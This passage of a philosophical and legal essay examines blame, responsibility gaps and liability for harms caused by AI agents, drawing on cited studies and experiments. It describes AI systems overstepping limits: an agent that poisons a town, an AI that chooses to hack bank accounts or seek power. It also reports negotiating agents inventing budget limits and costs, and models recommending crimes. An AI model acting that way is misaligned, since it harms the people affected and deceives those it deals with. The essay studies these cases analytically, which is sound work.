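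Without spite, each agent will accept anything from 3 upwards, so they can agree on many different splits. If *s* is 0.5 for both, each insists on at least 4.3, so they can agree only on a nearly equal split. If *s* is above 1 for both, each demands more than half, and they fight even though settling would leave both with more resources. Real agents would also be unsure what the other would accept, so a narrower range of possible deals makes a damaging mistake more likely.

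Macé and colleagues suggest several ways that training could produce spite. If developers keep whichever agent does best relative to its rivals, an agent can succeed by harming the others instead of improving its own performance. A model might also learn spite by imitating people who take revenge when it does them no good. Developers could reduce the incentive to harm rivals by scoring each agent on its own results. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that such measures would prevent spite in a system whose alignment had otherwise failed, but they think some of them would be easy enough to be worth trying.

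However, an indifferent agent's goal doesn't reliably limit the harm it does. It might torture people or take hostages without ill will if it found that useful. People also commit atrocities that defeat their own purposes. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, wanted a self-sufficient farming society. They forced city dwellers onto the land and treated them as enemies, yet relied on them to grow rice. The city dwellers didn't know how, and huge numbers of people starved.

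An AI system could be inconsistent if its behaviour came from many separate habits rather than one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think such a system might be less prone to extreme power-seeking, although it could still plan and respond to incentives. Its behaviour would also be harder to predict from its goals. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code recommended crimes that served no evident purpose. So we can't assume an AI system won't hurt people just because it would gain nothing by doing so.

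The worst outcomes that Althaus and Baumann describe don't require a malicious machine. The official in ORDERS could be a sadist, and an agent with no ill will could give him the power to hurt millions of people. Testing that agent for malice would reveal nothing. Althaus and Baumann therefore want better ways to detect malevolent people before they gain power, including the people whose feedback shapes advanced AI. They note that a clever person can easily get through existing questionnaires and interviews undetected.

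## What each account implies for blame

After the poisoning in SIDE EFFECT, the townspeople might blame somebody, which means judging that person to be at fault and resenting them for it. They might also want somebody to pay for clean water and hospital treatment, or want a court to punish the culprit. They would surely want the company to switch the agent off.

Blame and punishment require a culprit who deserves them, but liability, the legal duty to pay, often doesn't. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example from ancient Rome, where slaves were not legal persons but often ran businesses for their masters. A master was liable for the whole of any deal he had ordered, and for other deals only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage. Nobody had to show that the master had behaved badly. Switching a system off requires even less, because a risk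 of further harm can be enough. It would make sense to switch off the grid system in MISTAKE if it might overload another line, even if its ignorance was entirely innocent.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, oppose punishing AI systems because punishment presupposes somebody who can deserve blame. They add that punishment may have no effect, since an AI agent can reappear in another form. For example, deleting the copy that ran the chemical plant would leave every other copy unchanged.

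Someone may also have a duty to put things right without being at fault. Devitt, who writes about AI in the military, calls this role responsibility and distinguishes it from causal, moral and legal responsibility. A water authority that had nothing to do with the poisoning may still have to clean the river.

### The responsibility gap

If the agent can't deserve blame, it may seem that the people behind it must. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes they don't. His argument runs roughly as follows:

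1. People are responsible only for what they can foresee and control.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that its makers and operators can neither foresee nor control.
3. So they are not responsible for those acts.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.

Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, and rejected all three. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not responsible enough to take the blame.

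In 2016 John Danaher described a related *retribution gap*. People want somebody to suffer for a terrible harm, but a robot is not a fitting target and its makers may not deserve to suffer. Compensation can't close this gap, because people might still want retribution even if a company paid every victim in full. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports that Danaher expected such gaps to encourage scapegoating and even vigilantism.

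The usual reply is that people can foresee the kind of harm a machine might do even if they can't foresee the particular act. Gervais and Nay therefore focus on the decision to deploy a system rather than the moment of harm. A developer who knows that an agent behaves unpredictably, and puts it in charge of something dangerous without safeguards, consciously takes a risk. That can amount to recklessness even if nobody could have predicted the act. A firm also can't protect itself by declining to test its product, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

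Gervais and Nay support their argument with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server while files went missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. Over 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. Their instructions covered goals but not tactics, and they regularly invented budget limits and costs. A firm that sends such an agent to negotiate can hardly claim that deception was unforeseeable. The first experiment is weaker support for their larger point, because persistence in building a server is little evidence of what an agent will do when people are in its way.

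The reply answers most of Matthias's gap. If a harm was unforeseeable and everyone took proper care, it is a misfortune, and it isn't clear that we should blame anyone. Danaher's gap is harder to close. Suppose an engineer skips one safety test and ten thousand people die. She is at fault, but she doesn't deserve the punishment we would give someone who murdered ten thousand people. Yet the bereaved may feel that no lesser punishment would be enough.

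People may also blame the wrong person. Devitt worries about soldiers who have to approve targets that an AI system has chosen. She expects society to punish these operators when civilians die, while the people who created and deployed the system largely escape punishment. On her account, an operator is blameworthy only if she understood the situation, could have intervened and was free to decide. An operator with a few seconds to approve each target may meet none of these conditions. Something similar may have happened after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Mukherjee and Chang note that prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

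### Who is to blame in three of the cases

Suppose first that AI systems can't be morally responsible, so that only people can deserve blame.

In SIDE EFFECT, blame depends largely on what the managers knew. If they never looked at the agent's plans, they didn't want the poisoning or anything they knew would require it, so Kekes and Calder would find no evildoer at the company. The managers might still deserve blame for negligence, but not the gravest kind of blame. If a manager read the plan and approved it because he wanted the output, Calder could condemn him, and so could Garrard if the manager gave no weight to the town's safety. Kekes would still require ill will. Arendt's description best fits managers who talked about throughput every day and never asked where the waste went. Card could condemn the widest range of parties, including negligent managers and a developer that knew its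 product ignored whatever the target left out.

All five would probably blame the official in ORDERS, although Kekes would want to know whether he acted from malevolence. Arendt would want to know whether he had thought about what he was doing, but she would hold him guilty either way. Mukherjee and Chang draw on criminal law's innocent-agent doctrine, under which a person who uses someone who can't be guilty, such as a small child, to carry out a crime has committed it himself. By the same reasoning, the official has killed the people on the list.

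ORDERS differs from the Holocaust in how many people share the guilt. Eichmann needed clerks, railwaymen and guards, each of whom could be blamed for taking part, while the official in ORDERS needs only the agent. A regime that automates its killing may therefore have just as many victims but only a handful of culprits. The official is still fully to blame, so this isn't a responsibility gap.

In NO SINGLE CAUSE, Kekes, Calder and Garrard would at first have nobody to condemn, because none of the firms wanted anyone to starve and none could see what the systems were doing together. Card could blame a regulator who did nothing, or condemn the practice without condemning anyone in it.

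Devitt discusses Neta Crawford's work on civilian deaths in war. Crawford separates genuine accidents from deaths that follow predictably from an army's rules, training and choice of weapons. She argues that armies blame such deaths on a few bad soldiers, and that the organisation itself should bear moral responsibility. Holding the organisation responsible works for an army, which has a command structure and can rewrite its rules, but the firms in NO SINGLE CAUSE have no common command. Early on, we can say at most that somebody should take on the job of watching the whole market. Once a regulator has that job and the evictions have begun, failing to act is an ordinary fault, and every account can be used to examine why the regulator failed.

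If AI systems can be responsible, the agent in SIDE EFFECT is another culprit on Garrard's and Card's accounts, and perhaps on Calder's. It doesn't follow that the managers are less to blame. Two burglars who rob a house together are each fully guilty. People who fear that blaming machines would excuse their makers assume that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out. People may in fact assign blame that way, but that is not a good reason to think the makers deserve less of it.

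### Can a developer be more than complicit?

Calder adds to Card's theory the condition that an evildoer must be close to the victim or the harm, whether socially, physically or through their own agency. He draws on feminist ethicists such as Nel Noddings, who held that neglecting relations is a primary form of evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Calder holds that without such closeness, what someone did is too weakly connected to what the victim suffered to be anything worse than complicity.

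A developer usually has no social or physical tie to the people its product harms, so its closeness to the harm depends on its agency. Three different developers could have been behind the agent that poisoned the town. One published a general-purpose model years ago, and a stranger adapted it to run the plant. Another sold the agent to the plant, knowing about its defect. A third runs the agent on its own servers, can read its plans and could stop it at any moment. The first developer is at most complicit, and perhaps not even that. The third seems close enough to do evil, and because Calder's condition adds to Card's theory, this developer wouldn't need to have wanted the harm, and inexcusably ignoring the plans might be enough.

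The developer that sold the agent is the difficult case, because its blame depends partly on whether the agent is responsible too. If the agent is responsible, its decision comes between the developer and the town, much as a buyer's decision comes between a gun dealer and a murder. If it isn't, there is one fewer responsible agent in between, and the poisoning looks more like an explosion set off by a timer. So anyone who denies that machines can be responsible has a reason to treat their makers as more directly responsible for the harm. The comparison is imperfect because a person who sets a timer knows what will happen, but this developer knew most of what it needed to know, since it knew what its agent would disregard.

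*What is complicity?*, a set of reading notes on a book by Lepora and Goodin, describes two measures for grading such cases. *Proximity* is how close a contribution is to the harm in the chain of causes, and *centrality* is how much the harm depended on it. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution if, in any similar situation, the murder would not have happened without it. A back-up assassin who never fires is only potentially essential, because he would have mattered if the first one had missed.

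A developer's contribution is less central if the plant could easily have bought an equally dangerous agent from a competitor. This result is uncomfortable because every company in a crowded market could say that a rival would have made the sale, and Arendt rejected Eichmann's version of that defence. Centrality may affect how much difference a contribution made, but it doesn't excuse the contribution.

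Calder's condition has a similar weakness. AI lets people do enormous harm to distant strangers, and a long chain of suppliers, subcontractors and automated agents can separate any of those involved from the harm. If distance reduces evil to complicity, companies can reduce their guilt on paper by adding intermediaries, without making anyone safer. Calder could answer that complicity can also deserve severe blame. A developer that knowingly sells a killing machine to a dictator would gain little from being called complicit rather than evil.

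### How people judge

Stuart and Kneer had 513 Americans each read one of twelve versions of a short story. In every version, Jarvis manages a farming company's fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

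Knowledge affected people's judgments far more than anything else. They thought polluting was wrong only if Jarvis did it knowingly, whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a machine. They blamed the company about as much as the man. Stuart and Kneer had expected people to hesitate to say that a robot "knew" something, so they also offered milder wording, such as "had information". Participants were no more inclined to choose the milder wording for the robot than for the man.

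When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the man or the company. They also blamed the knowing robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, which is the reverse of how we usually treat people. Stuart and Kneer's favoured explanation is that people look for a human to blame when harm actually occurs, which would avoid a responsibility gap. But the difference between the harmful and harmless versions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and nobody had predicted it, so the finding needs to be replicated.

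In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado gave participants a story about a crime. In the first experiment, participants blamed an AI that hacked bank accounts far more than the user who had only asked it to make money. Carro and Lagnado then varied who chose the crime, and in a further experiment they swapped the roles of the human and the AI. The table gives the average blame out of 100.

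| What happened | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an AI to hack accounts | User: 87 | AI: 47 |
| An AI tells a person to hack accounts | AI: 57 | Person: 87 |
| A user tells an AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | User: 50 | AI: 74 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | AI: 26 | Person: 94 |

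When both parties knowingly took part in the crime, participants blamed the human more, regardless of the human's role. When only one had chosen to commit it, participants blamed that one more. Further autonomy made little difference. In another version, the AI decided by itself to seek power and hacked the accounts to fund this, but its average blame score was still 73.

The fourth experiment added a developer. In one version, the developer found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the two developers about equally, although the first was reckless and the second may have been only negligent. Adding a developer hardly changed what participants thought of the AI, but it reduced their ratings of the user. The drop was clear in the version with the innocent request, even though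 this user had also left the system unsupervised.

In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool scored 79, the model 70 and the user 28, compared with 50 for the user when the AI was described as a single system.

Other findings are mixed. Banks reports that people generally blame AI agents more than humans for similar behaviour. Carro and Lagnado cite a healthcare study in which people judged AI and humans about equally, and other studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than drivers.

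### Evidence or error?

Stuart and Kneer accept that their results can't show whether a machine deserves blame. They defend such research because blame is a social practice, so even a mistaken habit of blaming machines could come to matter in law and politics, and because designers need to know how people will react. A robot that learned from people's blame might also learn to prefer harm if people blamed it less when it did harm.

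Some of these judgments seem to be evidence about what blame depends on. Participants blamed agents more when the agents knew about the harm or chose the crime themselves, as most philosophers would recommend. They also expected more of a person given a criminal instruction than of an AI given one, presumably because they thought the person was freer to refuse.

In the two-component experiment, the user's average blame fell by almost half when the machine had two named parts. This looks like an error, because the user did the same thing and the two parts didn't change how foreseeable the theft was. A company could exploit this effect by describing its product as a collection of modules.

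It is also unclear what participants meant by blame. They may have meant only that the AI caused the loss, as when we blame the weather for a late train. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, the AI scored 78 for blame and 80 for causing the loss, which fits that reading. But when the user ordered the hacking, the AI scored only 47 for blame and 62 for causing the loss, so participants did not treat the two questions as the same.

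No experiment of this kind can settle whether a machine is responsible. In the stories given to participants, the robot knew about the pollution, or the AI chose to hack the accounts. Whether real systems know and choose things in the relevant sense is disputed, so a high blame score shows only that most people would blame them if they did.

### Liability without a guilty machine

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers settle whether AI systems have intentions. Mukherjee and Chang think a system's autonomy can shield everyone involved from liability. They imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool.

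Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would assess blame by how people and companies behaved, not by what a program had in mind. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Those who design, maintain and use the program would have to take reasonable care, and nobody could lower that standard by replacing a human employee with a machine. For example, if a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, a court would treat the chatbot like a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist.

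The argument depends on why the law considers people's mental states at all. Requiring prosecutors to prove that someone understood his words were threatening protects other speakers, who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of making a mistake. That reason doesn't apply to a program, because it has no freedom of speech to lose.

Ayres and Balkin would hold the people responsible for an AI program liable for failing to take reasonable care, even where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human wrongdoer. If criminal courts adopted this rule, a plant manager who carelessly let an AI agent poison a town might face the same charge as one who did so on purpose. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is much more convincing for their own examples, defamation and copyright, where the question is mostly who pays.

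Gervais and Nay think it is a mistake to insist that AI systems lack intentions, because the law has never treated intention as only a matter of what someone was thinking. In a well-known American case, a man who said he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm had to go through with the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also attribute intentions to corporations. Gervais and Nay would let courts do the same for AI systems, one legal purpose at a time, based on five factors: how independently the system acts, whether it persists in a goal, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is.

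Gervais and Nay seem right that a finding of intention in an accident case wouldn't make an AI system a legal person. The finding wouldn't let the system sign contracts, own property or claim rights, and a human or a company would still bear the liability. A more serious problem is that some of the factors have nothing to do with intention. A system that persists through obstacles may well be aiming at something, but being opaque or talking to children doesn't make that more likely. Those two factors are good reasons for making a company pay. Calling them evidence of intention brings in the condemnation that goes with the word without showing that the system intended anything, which is the confusion that critics of "evil" complain about.

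Mukherjee and Chang propose something similar, but as a way of finding human fault. A court would examine what goal a system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intention, foresight and care. The safeguards are good evidence about the developer, who chose them, but the system's goals are poorer evidence about the user, who in their example wanted only a report.

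In practice, courts may not need to discuss a machine's intentions. Gervais and Nay describe a lawsuit over a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI platform. The suit did not claim that the chatbot meant any harm. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool whose words were protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case proceed, focusing on the product's design and on whether the company should have known that users might become dependent on it.

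A negligence claim like this can still fail if nobody could have predicted how the harm came about. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was a close enough cause of the harm to justify liability. Foreseeability can matter at each stage. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, recommends relaxing the foreseeability requirement at the duty stage, so that a developer couldn't deny owing any duty just because an AI agent caused the injury in a new way. Courts would still examine the facts closely at the later stages to limit liability.

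The article justifies its proposal on the grounds that AI systems are opaque because developers choose accuracy and efficiency over designs that people can understand. Gervais and Nay disagree and call opacity a structural feature of how these systems are built. If they are right, it is unfair to blame a developer for not making its model transparent, but the developer still chose to put an opaque model in charge of something dangerous. A harder objection is that the proposal may only postpone the problem, because a claimant who gets past the first stage can still lose at the last for the same reason if the injury came about in a strange enough way. If courts relaxed that stage too, developers would be liable for harms they could not have foreseen. That may be good policy, but it would no longer base liability on fault.

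Gervais and Nay also suggest making it a crime to deploy a dangerous system without adequate controls, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Two companies that took the same risk would then face the same charge, even if one harmed no one and the other killed three hundred people. They warn that a broadly worded offence could discourage useful work. The bereaved would also see the offender sentenced for the risk she took and not for the number of people who died.
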